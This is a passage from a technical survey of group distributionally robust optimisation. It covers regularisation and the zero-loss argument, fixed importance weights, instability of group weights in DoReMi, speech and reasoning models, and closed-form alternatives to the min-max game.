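| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 40.4% → 37.8% | 93.4% → 86.7% |
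| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% → 25.0% | 85.1% → 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9% → 65.7% | 99.0% → 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% → 66.0% | 83.3% → 77.7% |

CelebA fits the zero-loss argument best, since the two objectives gave identical test results under standard settings. Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO did 17 points better even though both models classified every training image correctly. The argument applies to the end point of training, but real runs stop slightly short of zero loss, and the path they take can affect what the model learns.

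Regularisation alone didn't help. A model that can't fit everything has to make errors somewhere, and training on average loss puts them in the small groups, where they raise it least. Group DRO prevents this, so group DRO and regularisation need to be used together.

Strong weight penalties improved worst-group accuracy in the image models but not in BERT. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to the result with no penalty or worse. Early stopping produced the whole gain, from 66.4% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The early-stopped run lasted three epochs, which is the length BERT's developers recommend, so the "strong regularisation" for the paper's one language model was a fine-tuning run of normal length.

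The paper doesn't explain why the penalties failed on BERT, but the optimiser may be part of the reason. AdamW, a common version of Adam, applies the penalty as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Ignoring the gradients, a whole run multiplies the weights by

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Over 20 epochs of MultiNLI at BERT's settings, the learning rates add up to about 1.3. A decay of 0.01 therefore shrinks the weights by about 1%, which is unlikely to prevent memorisation. A decay of 1 shrinks them by about 72%, which could erase much of what BERT learned in pretraining. There may be no useful setting in between.

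### Adjusting for group size

Even with regularisation, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that depends on the number of examples $n_g$ in each group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

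With $C = 2$, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 to that of the largest group, so the two groups count equally only when the small group's loss is about 0.23 lower. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, adjustments raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. On Waterbirds, $C = 4$ was too large and worsened performance on the larger groups.

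Group adjustments don't replace regularisation. If every group's loss is zero, only the adjustments remain in the objective, and no change to the model can reduce them. The team didn't test adjustments on MultiNLI because stronger regularisation penalties hadn't helped BERT, so their experiments don't show whether adjustments help a language model.

Group DRO can help even when the groups are inexact. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for average-loss training. This matters for text, where the right way to divide the data is often unclear.

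### Why fixed weights fade

Importance weighting is a simpler way to help small groups. It multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight, such as one divided by its group's share of the data, so there is no maximisation step. It still has the same problem at zero loss, which suggests that the min-max structure isn't the cause.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The class weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs most of them gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

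A short calculation shows why. When a classifier is right by a large margin $m$, its loss is approximately $e^{-m}$. Multiplying the loss by 256 gives

$$256\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln 256)} \approx e^{-(m - 5.5)}$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins. A shift of 5.5 is large when a typical margin is 5 but small when it is 100.

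A weight penalty limits this growth, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of importance weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't restore it. Dropout doesn't penalise large weights, and BERT's standard settings already include it. With a weight penalty, the influence of the importance weights depends on the penalty's strength, so it is hard to know what importance weights to choose. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) adds that early stopping and strong penalties can make the importance weights matter without improving generalisation.

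Adding noise during training can also prevent memorisation. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) used differentially private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds random noise so that no single example has much influence. They proved that this limits the gap between training and test behaviour. On CelebA, sampling small groups more often improved accuracy on blond men with this method but had little effect with ordinary training.

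### Is balancing the data enough?

Fixed weights worked poorly on MultiNLI even with early stopping. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for average-loss training and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal sampling seemed to emphasise the smallest group too much at the expense of the others. On the two image datasets, it came within six points of group DRO.

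Fixed weights and group DRO can reach different solutions because a neural network's loss isn't convex. Suppose only three models are possible, with these losses on two groups:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO chooses C, but no fixed weighting does, because under any weights C's weighted loss is 0.6 and at least one of A and B has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example and prove that suitable weights do exist when the loss is convex.

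Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with more tuning. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times. They also tested subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one, and added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. BERT was again the model for text. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

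| Dataset | Average-loss training | Equal sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

Tuning accounts for much of group DRO's earlier advantage on images. In Sagawa and colleagues' own tuned comparison, average-loss training reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. But on MultiNLI, the extra tuning improved average-loss training by barely a point, and group DRO still led every other method by more than eight points.

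Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too harsh for MultiNLI. Only about 7% of its examples contain a negation word, so the shortcut is mild. Subsampling removes it by cutting the training set to about 9,100 examples, which throws away most of what the model could learn. Group DRO can shift the weights by a smaller amount. On CivilComments, however, simple balancing did at least as well as group DRO, so the MultiNLI result doesn't hold for all text datasets.

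The same study tested how much each method depends on regularisation. With almost no weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by these amounts, averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | Fall in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 9.4 points |
| Equal sampling | 12 points |
| Subsampling | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 10.3 points |

Group DRO isn't unusually dependent on regularisation by this measure, since it lost only about a point more than average-loss training. Subsampling barely needs regularisation because it removes examples altogether, so the model can't memorise them. The best group DRO run on MultiNLI used a weight decay of only 0.001 and stopped after about five epochs, which agrees with the earlier finding that BERT needs a short run more than a strong penalty.

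Papers still vary in how strongly they regularise group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses an unusually large weight decay to avoid overfitting small groups. *Not Safe for All* (2026) applies group DRO to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with an ordinary weight decay of 0.01, three epochs of training and no group adjustment.

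### Pretraining rarely reaches zero loss

Sagawa and colleagues treat generative models as an exception because they can't approach zero training loss. Text is partly unpredictable. If a passage could continue with either of two equally likely words, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Some kinds of text are less predictable than others, so lowering the loss on one kind can raise it on another. The average and worst-case objectives then have different solutions, and group DRO can change the model without extra regularisation.

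A model could still memorise its training text if it saw the text often enough, but pretraining usually passes over most of its data about once. The model therefore predicts each passage before it has trained on it, which makes the training loss close to the loss on new text. In *K2-Horizon*, the largest model's loss was still about 0.9 after well over 100,000 steps. A large gap between training and test results, like the one group DRO produced on images, is therefore unlikely.

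This could change as developers run short of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that computing power is growing faster than the supply of natural text, which makes repeated passes over the same data more attractive. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that such repetition eventually causes overfitting, and that the best weight decay is then 30 times the usual value. They trained on the average loss, with no groups or opponent, so if group DRO needed strong regularisation in such a run, ordinary pretraining would need it too.

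### Fine-tuning might

Fine-tuning is more likely to reach the zero-loss regime. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that many developers fine-tune for more than one epoch, with two for Olmo 3 and "multiple epochs" for Llama 3. In its experiments on long worked solutions, repeating the data improved results until the model predicted almost every training token correctly.

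A model can have near-perfect token accuracy while its loss is still well above zero. If it gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, it ranks that token first, but its loss on the token is still 0.51. The group weights could therefore continue to affect training for some time after accuracy has levelled off.

Few group DRO studies test this on models that generate text. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) uses group DRO to reduce social bias during fine-tuning, but only in BERT-type encoders. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma on the opinions of people in five countries, giving more weight to countries whose preferences the model predicted badly. Over five runs, this improved loss and accuracy for the worst-predicted country.

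Their loss, like CAPO's, has a finite target, which they present as a protection against overfitting. A model could still reach zero loss by hitting the target on every training example. The experiment compares robust with ordinary training but doesn't vary the strength of regularisation, so it can't show whether robust training needs more regularisation.

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) did vary regularisation in *STaR-DRO*. They fine-tuned Llama models to label messages between patients and healthcare providers, using a modified group DRO that gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult. The nine groups were types of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. On the three-billion-parameter model, raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss in all nine groups, by 0.016 to 0.068. The gap between the highest and lowest group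 losses narrowed from about 0.12 to 0.08.

Fodeh and colleagues take this as support for Sagawa and colleagues' argument, but the weight decay seems too weak to have had much effect. Training on 1,268 sentences for three epochs in batches of three takes about 1,268 updates. At the stated learning rate, the learning rates for all the updates sum to about 0.13. By the formula above, a decay of 0.1 therefore shrinks the weights by about 1.3% over the run, and a decay of 0.01 by about 0.13%. The decay also acts only on a small adapter, because the original weights are frozen. Chance differences between runs could explain part of the improvement, and repeating each setting with several seeds would test this.

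The comparison also doesn't test stronger weight decay in ordinary fine-tuning. If it lowered the loss just as much without group weights, it would be good general advice for small datasets rather than a specific need of group DRO. The results also don't suggest that the model had reached zero loss. Adding standard group DRO to the same model reduced the average validation loss across groups from 0.328 to 0.301, so the group weights still had an effect after three epochs.

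A better test would be to fine-tune one generative model with each objective, for between one and 20 epochs and at several strengths of weight decay, and record each group's training and test loss. If the zero-loss argument is right, group DRO's advantage should shrink as the training losses approach zero, and stopping earlier should restore it.

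## Does group DRO training become unstable in language models, and is it worse at larger sizes?

Group DRO can become unstable, but most of the evidence comes from small models and speech recognisers. The main sign that size makes it worse is a 2023 pretraining experiment in which group DRO did better than ordinary training for a model with 280 million parameters but worse for one with one billion. No one has shown that the larger model's training oscillated or diverged, and the explanation for its poor result is still a hypothesis. More recently, group weighting improved the reasoning of models with up to eight billion parameters, although the method limited how far the weights could move.

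### The update rule

Group DRO alternates between two updates. The first changes the weight $q_g$ of each group $g$, and the second changes the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g$$

Here $L_g$ is the current loss on group $g$, $\eta$ is the step size for the weights, and $\eta_\theta$ is the model's learning rate. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one.

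Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 2 and 1. With $\eta = 1$, each step multiplies the ratio of the weights by $e$, or about 2.7. The harder group's weight goes from 0.50 to 0.73 after one step, 0.88 after two and 0.99 after five. A smaller $\eta$ only delays this. With $\eta = 0.01$, the weight reaches 0.99 after about 500 steps, which is still early in most pretraining runs.

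Group DRO is designed to concentrate weight on the group with the highest loss, but this becomes a problem when training can't reduce that group's loss any further. The group then keeps nearly all the weight, and the model almost stops learning from the other group.

The weights can also oscillate. Suppose a model has one parameter and two groups with losses $(\theta-1)^2/2$ and $(\theta+1)^2/2$. The solution is $\theta = 0$ with equal weights. Near this solution, with a model learning rate of 0.1 and $\eta = 1$, the parameter and the weights circle it about once every 20 steps, and the oscillation shrinks by about 5% per step. Below $\eta \approx 0.026$, they do not oscillate. The curvature of the losses damps the motion here, much as the penalty did in the game $xy$, but noisy losses from small batches could keep restarting the oscillation.

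### Groups of unequal difficulty

A high loss doesn't always mean that a group needs more training, because some kinds of text are less predictable than others. In the example, suppose the lowest achievable losses are 1.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The model is nearly as good as it can be on the first group and has much more to learn about the second, but group DRO shifts weight to the first because its raw loss is 2 and the second group's is 1.

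Excess loss corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the achievable loss, usually a reference model's loss on the same text. The excess losses are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second group's weight rises to 0.88 after five steps. If training then brings that group's excess loss down to 0.1, the weights stop changing.

The estimates don't need to be exact, because an error shared by every group cancels when the weights are normalised. But if the estimate is too low for only one group, that group looks worse than it is and can get too much weight.

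### Topic CVaR and its optimiser

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) trained transformer language models on mixtures of news and Yelp reviews, then tested them on reviews. Perplexity was 32 for a model trained only on reviews and 43 when news made up 90% of the training text.

Topic CVaR sorts sentences into 10 topics and lets the opponent raise any topic's share of the data by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The method measures excess loss against a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with average-loss training on the same mixture.

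Removing either part of the design caused problems. With raw losses, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews. Without topics, the opponent could put weight on individual sentences, and perplexity rose above 80 because the hardest sentences were often garbled.

Oren and colleagues warn that topic CVaR can be unstable when $\alpha$ is small. To guard against this, they never set $\alpha$ below 0.2, kept every topic at no less than a tenth of its natural share, and calculated each topic's loss as a moving average. With these safeguards, training reliably converged to similar validation losses.

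Sagawa and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the topic CVaR paper, later reported that its optimiser was unstable under some settings. The optimiser ranks topics by their average past loss and gives those with the highest losses as much weight as the limit allows. If two topics are equally common, $\alpha = 0.5$, and their losses are 1.01 and 1.00, the first topic gets all the weight. A tiny change in the losses that reversed their order would move all the weight to the second. Starting from equal weights, the exponential rule with $\eta = 1$ raises the first topic's weight only from 0.50 to 0.5025.

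Sagawa and colleagues say this gradual update is important for stability, but they don't show the unstable runs, and their convergence proof covers only convex losses.

### Outliers

Outliers also cause instability, at least when the opponent can choose individual examples. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied two such methods, which need no predefined groups. One applies CVaR to single examples. The other, χ²-DRO, uses a squared distance to limit how far the weights can move from the original data.

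On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, test accuracy jumped up and down with both methods while the training and test losses fell steadily. The model was a two-layer network trained on 5,049 examples. Accuracy can jump without much change in the loss because accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each example falls on. If a model's probability for the correct answer slips from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises by only 0.04, but the prediction becomes wrong.

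To test whether outliers were the cause, Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 examples that were hardest for an ordinary model, in five rounds of 200. Both methods became stable, but they became unstable again when the team flipped 20% of the remaining labels. The second result is more convincing, because removing the hardest fifth of a dataset could make many methods look more stable.

Their remedy, DORO, ignores a small share of the highest-loss examples in each batch. They tested it with BERT on CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless comments, and ran each method five times. These are the test accuracies with 95% confidence intervals:

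| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 92.0% ± 0.2 | 64.6% ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 89.1% ± 0.8 | 63.9% ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 90.5% ± 0.7 | 68.0% ± 2.1 |
| χ²-DRO | 90.1% ± 0.9 | 65.6% ± 1.5 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 90.1% ± 1.1 | 67.2% ± 2.5 |

DORO's gains on text are uncertain because the intervals overlap. The table also can't show whether training was unstable, since each result comes from the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

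Zhai and colleagues measured the stability of an image network trained on CelebA. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21.5 points with CVaR, 16.8 with CVaR and DORO, and 8.6 with average-loss training. DORO, which drops suspected outliers, therefore removed only part of the extra fluctuation.

Group DRO should be less sensitive to outliers when the groups are large, because one mislabelled example barely changes the average loss of a thousand. Using excess loss, which subtracts a reference model's loss from the model's own, also helps because garbled text is hard for the reference model too. In small fine-tuning groups, each wrong answer has a larger effect on the average.

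### DoReMi and the one-billion-parameter proxy

DoReMi, the data-mixing method described earlier, trains three models in turn. Xie and colleagues applied it to The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 domains:

1. A small reference model trains normally on the default mixture.
2. A proxy model of the same size trains with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference. Every batch samples the domains equally, and the weights scale their losses.
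3. The average of the domain weights over the proxy's run becomes the new mixture, and a larger main model trains normally on text sampled in those proportions.

Proxy training includes two safeguards. Tokens that the proxy predicts better than the reference count as zero excess loss, which keeps every domain's excess loss non-negative, and each update mixes 0.1% of a uniform distribution into the domain weights. Xie and colleagues set the step size $\eta$ to 1 without tuning it extensively.

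Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the mixture from a 280-million-parameter proxy raised average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 points. Perplexity improved in all 22 domains, even those that now had much less data. The share of arXiv papers, for example, fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, while the share of general web text from Pile-CC rose from 11% to 61%.

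The proxies themselves did less well as they grew. Xie and colleagues compared each one with two ordinarily trained models of the same size, one using the default mixture and the other using the new mixture. The table gives the loss per token, averaged over domains:

| Size | Default mixture | New mixture | Group DRO proxy | Domains where the proxy beat the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.32 | 2.13 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
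| One billion | 1.87 | 1.83 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

The larger proxy's perplexity was about 16% higher than the ordinary model's. The proxy seems to have failed at its own objective, so better regularisation isn't the obvious remedy. A copy of the reference model would have an excess loss of zero in every domain, so a well-trained proxy should have a worst excess loss of zero or less. But the proxy did worse in every domain than the ordinary one-billion-parameter model, which used the same mixture as the reference.

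This is the strongest evidence of a size effect, but it doesn't show oscillation. Xie and colleagues report no loss spikes or divergence, and found that the domain weights varied mostly early in a run. Poor optimisation without instability would also fit the results.

They also compared mixtures from four sizes of proxy by using each to train an eight-billion-parameter model:

| Source of the mixture | Average loss | Loss in the worst domain |
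|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70-million-parameter proxy | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150-million-parameter proxy | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280-million-parameter proxy | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| One-billion-parameter proxy | 1.54 | 1.58 |

Even the poorly trained one-billion-parameter proxy produced a mixture that beat the default in all 22 domains. But this mixture did worse than the one from the 280-million-parameter proxy. The larger proxy was closer in size to the main model, so a mismatch in size doesn't explain the drop. The two proxies also upweighted different sources of web text, which Xie and colleagues think may mean that the weights have several local optima. The table gives only one result per proxy size, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

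### Reweighting or resampling

Xie and colleagues suggest two related explanations for the larger proxy's failure, but they didn't test either. One is that the group DRO optimiser works less well in larger models. The other is that the proxy multiplies losses by the domain weights, while the main model samples more text from the important domains.

Reweighting makes the gradient noisier. Each of the proxy's batches has 512 examples, only about 23 from each domain. At the average weights from the 280-million-parameter run, the 23 from Pile-CC account for 61% of the total weight. If examples from every domain have equally noisy gradients, the weighted batch is about as noisy as an ordinary batch of 60. Resampling instead of reweighting would keep the noise at the level of an ordinary batch of 512. But the smaller proxy trained with the same added noise and still beat its ordinary counterpart,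 so noise would explain worse results at larger sizes only if it hurts larger models more.

Repetition might also contribute. Enron emails make up 0.3% of the default mixture but 4.5% of the proxy's batches, so the proxy sees them 15 times as often. A larger model can memorise repeated text more easily, which would hurt its performance on new emails. This could explain worse results in the smallest domains but not in all 22.

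Experiments on translation support the resampling hypothesis. In *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021) treated each language pair as a group and found that existing DRO methods did worse than ordinary training. They attribute this partly to reweighting, which changes the effective learning rate from batch to batch, and transformers are very sensitive to the learning rate. Their method, which recalculates the weights once per epoch and resamples the data accordingly, outperformed both existing DRO methods and ordinary training.

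The objective was also too pessimistic for translation. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three language pairs, and another has a loss of 1.0 on all three. Group DRO ranks the second model higher because its worst loss is lower. Zhou and colleagues limited how far the group weights could move from the original data proportions, using the same squared distance as χ²-DRO. With their example limit, the worst-case loss is 0.64 for the first model and 1.0 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

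Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism of DoReMi in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*. They argue that proxy-based mixtures transfer poorly, so a developer who changes the model design, training settings or set of domains has to train the proxy again. This makes the method less useful, but it isn't evidence that the proxy's training is unstable.

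### Swinging weights in speech recognition

The clearest record of unstable group weights comes from speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, with each language as a group. They used the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which tends to be higher for longer recordings. Group DRO therefore gave a large weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, even though it was among the languages the models recognised best.

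Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the error rate of the worst-performing language in seven of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14. In the run whose language weights Bartelds and colleagues plotted, the weights swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and a single language had almost all the weight for long periods.

Their first remedy was to calculate each group's loss from batches with the same total length of audio. The second was to change the weight update so that a group's weight grows more slowly as it gets larger:

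$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\left(\dfrac{\eta L_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right)}{\sum_h q_h \exp\!\left(\dfrac{\eta L_h}{q_h + \alpha}\right)}$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the smoothing and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in topic CVaR. For the two groups whose losses stay at 2 and 1, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a small step size, the weights settle at 0.7 and 0.3, because $2/(0.7 + 0.1)$ and $1/(0.3 + 0.1)$ are both 2.5. At $\alpha = 1$, the smoothing is too weak to keep the harder group from ending up with all the weight in this example.

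Bartelds and colleagues tested each remedy on one set of six languages. The table gives the character error rate for the worst language, which can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors:

| Training | MMS | XLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0% | 114.8% |
| Group DRO | 62.2% | 92.9% |
| CTC-DRO, with both remedies | 57.5% | 71.5% |
| CTC-DRO without matched audio length | 84.6% | 115.2% |
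| CTC-DRO without smoothing | 102.1% | 194.2% |

The plotted run is the XLS-R run with group DRO in this table. Although its group weights fluctuated, it reduced the worst language's error rate by about 22 points compared with ordinary training. The average error rate rose from 29.9% to 36.8%, so the other languages got worse on average. Removing the smoothing from CTC-DRO was far more harmful, raising the MMS model's average error rate to 97.9%.

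These models transcribe speech and don't generate text, so the results are indirect evidence for language models. Bartelds and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for ordinary training and reused it for group DRO, which may have put group DRO at a disadvantage. Unequal losses are also a problem in text, because code, poetry and web pages differ greatly in how predictable they are. Excess loss is easier to calculate for text, though, because developers can use another language model as the reference.

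### Group DRO for reasoning

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applied group weights to reinforcement learning on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes with GRPO. Each problem's group depended on how often at least one of eight recent attempts was correct, so problems changed groups as the model improved. The weights multiplied the advantages, which gave some groups a stronger influence on the model. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct on the test problems:

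| Model size | Ordinary GRPO | With group weights | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 9.7% |
| Four billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 13.1% |
| Eight billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 9.0% |

The way Panaganti and colleagues calculate the group weights is probably the most important stabiliser. Standard group DRO multiplies the old weight by a new factor at every step, so the effect of even a small gap in loss builds up. Their method sets each weight from a moving average of the group's recent loss. If two groups' losses stay at 2 and 1, with a step size of 1, the harder group's share of the weight settles at 0.73, whereas under standard group DRO it would rise past 0.99.

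Training also clips the average losses, caps the weights, and uses a KL penalty. A problem changes groups only when its success rate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so that noise doesn't make it switch back and forth. The experiments don't remove these measures one at a time, so it isn't clear which ones are necessary.

The method is also milder than true worst-case training. GRPO's advantages average zero across the answers to each problem, so apart from the KL penalty, the group losses are zero until the model starts to differ from the version that wrote the answers. These losses don't directly measure how many problems the model gets wrong. In practice, the largest weights went to problems the model could already solve fairly often, rather than those it never solved.

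Putting all the weight on unsolved problems would probably have stopped learning, because GRPO's advantages are all zero when every answer to a problem is wrong. The error rate on the group of unsolved problems would stay high and its weight would keep growing, which is another form of the problem of unequal difficulty.

In a smaller experiment on the MATH dataset, Panaganti and colleagues compared their method with a version of group DRO that used fixed classes of problems. With fixed classes, the weight became concentrated on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for their method. They call this instability, but some concentration is expected when the goal is to improve the worst group. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary GRPO, 37.7% with fixed classes and 39.6% with their method, so the fixed-class version still beat ordinary training.

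### Does size make it worse?

The reasoning results show no sign that group weighting becomes less effective between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. But they come from the best checkpoint in each run, which could hide a decline later in training. Ramesh et al. and Fodeh et al. also found that group DRO helped the two- and three-billion-parameter models they fine-tuned.

These successes are compatible with DoReMi's result because the training was different. DoReMi's proxies started from random parameters, trained for 200,000 steps, and used a domain-weight update that can accumulate. The other models were already pretrained and needed much smaller changes. Group DRO may therefore be harder to use in pretraining than in fine-tuning, whatever the model's size.

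To test this directly, researchers could pretrain several sizes of one model family with group DRO, comparing loss reweighting with text resampling at each size and repeating each run with different seeds. Recording the group weights and losses throughout training would show whether the larger models oscillate or just learn more slowly. If resampling closed the gap at one billion parameters, the problem would be how DoReMi applied the weights, and developers could keep the worst-case objective.

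## How can developers train for the worst case without two players updating at once?

Developers can solve the inner maximisation with a formula, run the min-max game in advance and keep only its result, or alternate between searching for failures and retraining on them. In each approach, only one player learns at a time. OpenAI and Google both describe searching for attacks on their models and then training on what they find, but it isn't clear whether they do this to avoid the instability of simultaneous training.

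### Solving the inner maximisation exactly

Suppose the opponent puts weights $q_i$ on $n$ examples with losses $L_i$, and a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, called the temperature, discourages it from moving far from equal weights:

$$\max_q \; \sum_i q_i L_i - \tau \sum_i q_i \log(n q_i)$$

To solve this, define

$$F = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}\right), \qquad q_i^* = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

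Taking the logarithm of $q_i^*$ and rearranging gives $L_i = F + \tau \log(n q_i^*)$. Substituting this into the opponent's objective turns it into

$$F - \tau \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{q_i^*} = F - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = q^*$, so the maximum is $F$, a log-average of exponentiated losses. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, refer to this result as the Gibbs variational principle. For losses of 1, 2 and 5, it gives:

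| Temperature | Weights on the three examples | Value of $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 2.67, the mean |
| 5 | 22.5%, 27.5%, 50.0% | 2.97 |
| 1 | 1.7%, 4.7%, 93.6% | 3.97 |
| Near zero | 0%, 0%, 100% | 5, the maximum |

The gradient of $F$ is the average of the examples' gradients, weighted by $q^*$. Each training step therefore calculates the losses, converts them to weights, and updates the model. The weights depend only on the current losses, whereas in group DRO they build up over time. Because $F$ is a single function of the model's parameters, there is no second player whose updates could make training cycle.

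In the earlier example with two groups, whose losses were $(\theta-1)^2/2$ and $(\theta+1)^2/2$, group DRO oscillated around the solution at $\theta = 0$. Here the gradient of $F$ is $\theta + \tanh(\theta/\tau)$. With a temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter's distance from the solution shrinks by about 20% per step, without overshooting. At a temperature of 0.01, the same learning rate is too high, and the parameter eventually jumps between about −0.053 and 0.053. The formula removes the rotation, but a low temperature still requires a low learning rate.

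Some developers prefer to set a hard limit $\epsilon$ on the divergence instead of choosing a temperature. WARDEN, the method that gives extra weight to the hardest adversarial examples, does this by minimising

$$\lambda\epsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)$$

over both the model and $\lambda \ge 0$. The small constant $\kappa$ keeps the temperature, $\lambda + \kappa$, away from zero, and Zhang and colleagues include it for numerical stability. How they set $\lambda$ mattered a great deal. On Mistral 7B, attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time when they recalculated $\lambda$ at every step, 36.9% when they learned it gradually, and 53.6% when they fixed it at 5. CAPO without any reweighting had a rate of 44.1%. WARDEN also still searches for an embedding attack on each example, so the formula replaces only the opponent that chooses the weights.

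Training can still be unstable when a formula replaces the opponent. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a similar rewriting for the squared distance used in χ²-DRO is unstable when the distance has a hard limit. Earlier researchers had reported that it failed to converge in practice.

### The bias from small batches

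The formula requires the loss on every example, but a training step uses only one batch. Averaging $F$ over batches gives too low a value, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. With losses of 1, 2 and 5 at a temperature of 1, the full value is 3.97. Averaging over the three possible batches of two gives 3.43, and averaging over batches of one gives 2.67, the same as average-loss training.

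Levy and colleagues proved that batches also understate the worst-case loss for CVaR and χ²-DRO, and that the error shrinks as batches grow. In their experiments with linear image classifiers, the error was negligible at a batch size of 10. For the KL version, however, Gladin and colleagues say that reducing the bias takes much larger batches. Instead of enlarging the batches, they change the penalty so that no example's weight can exceed a set limit, which allows unbiased gradients from single examples.

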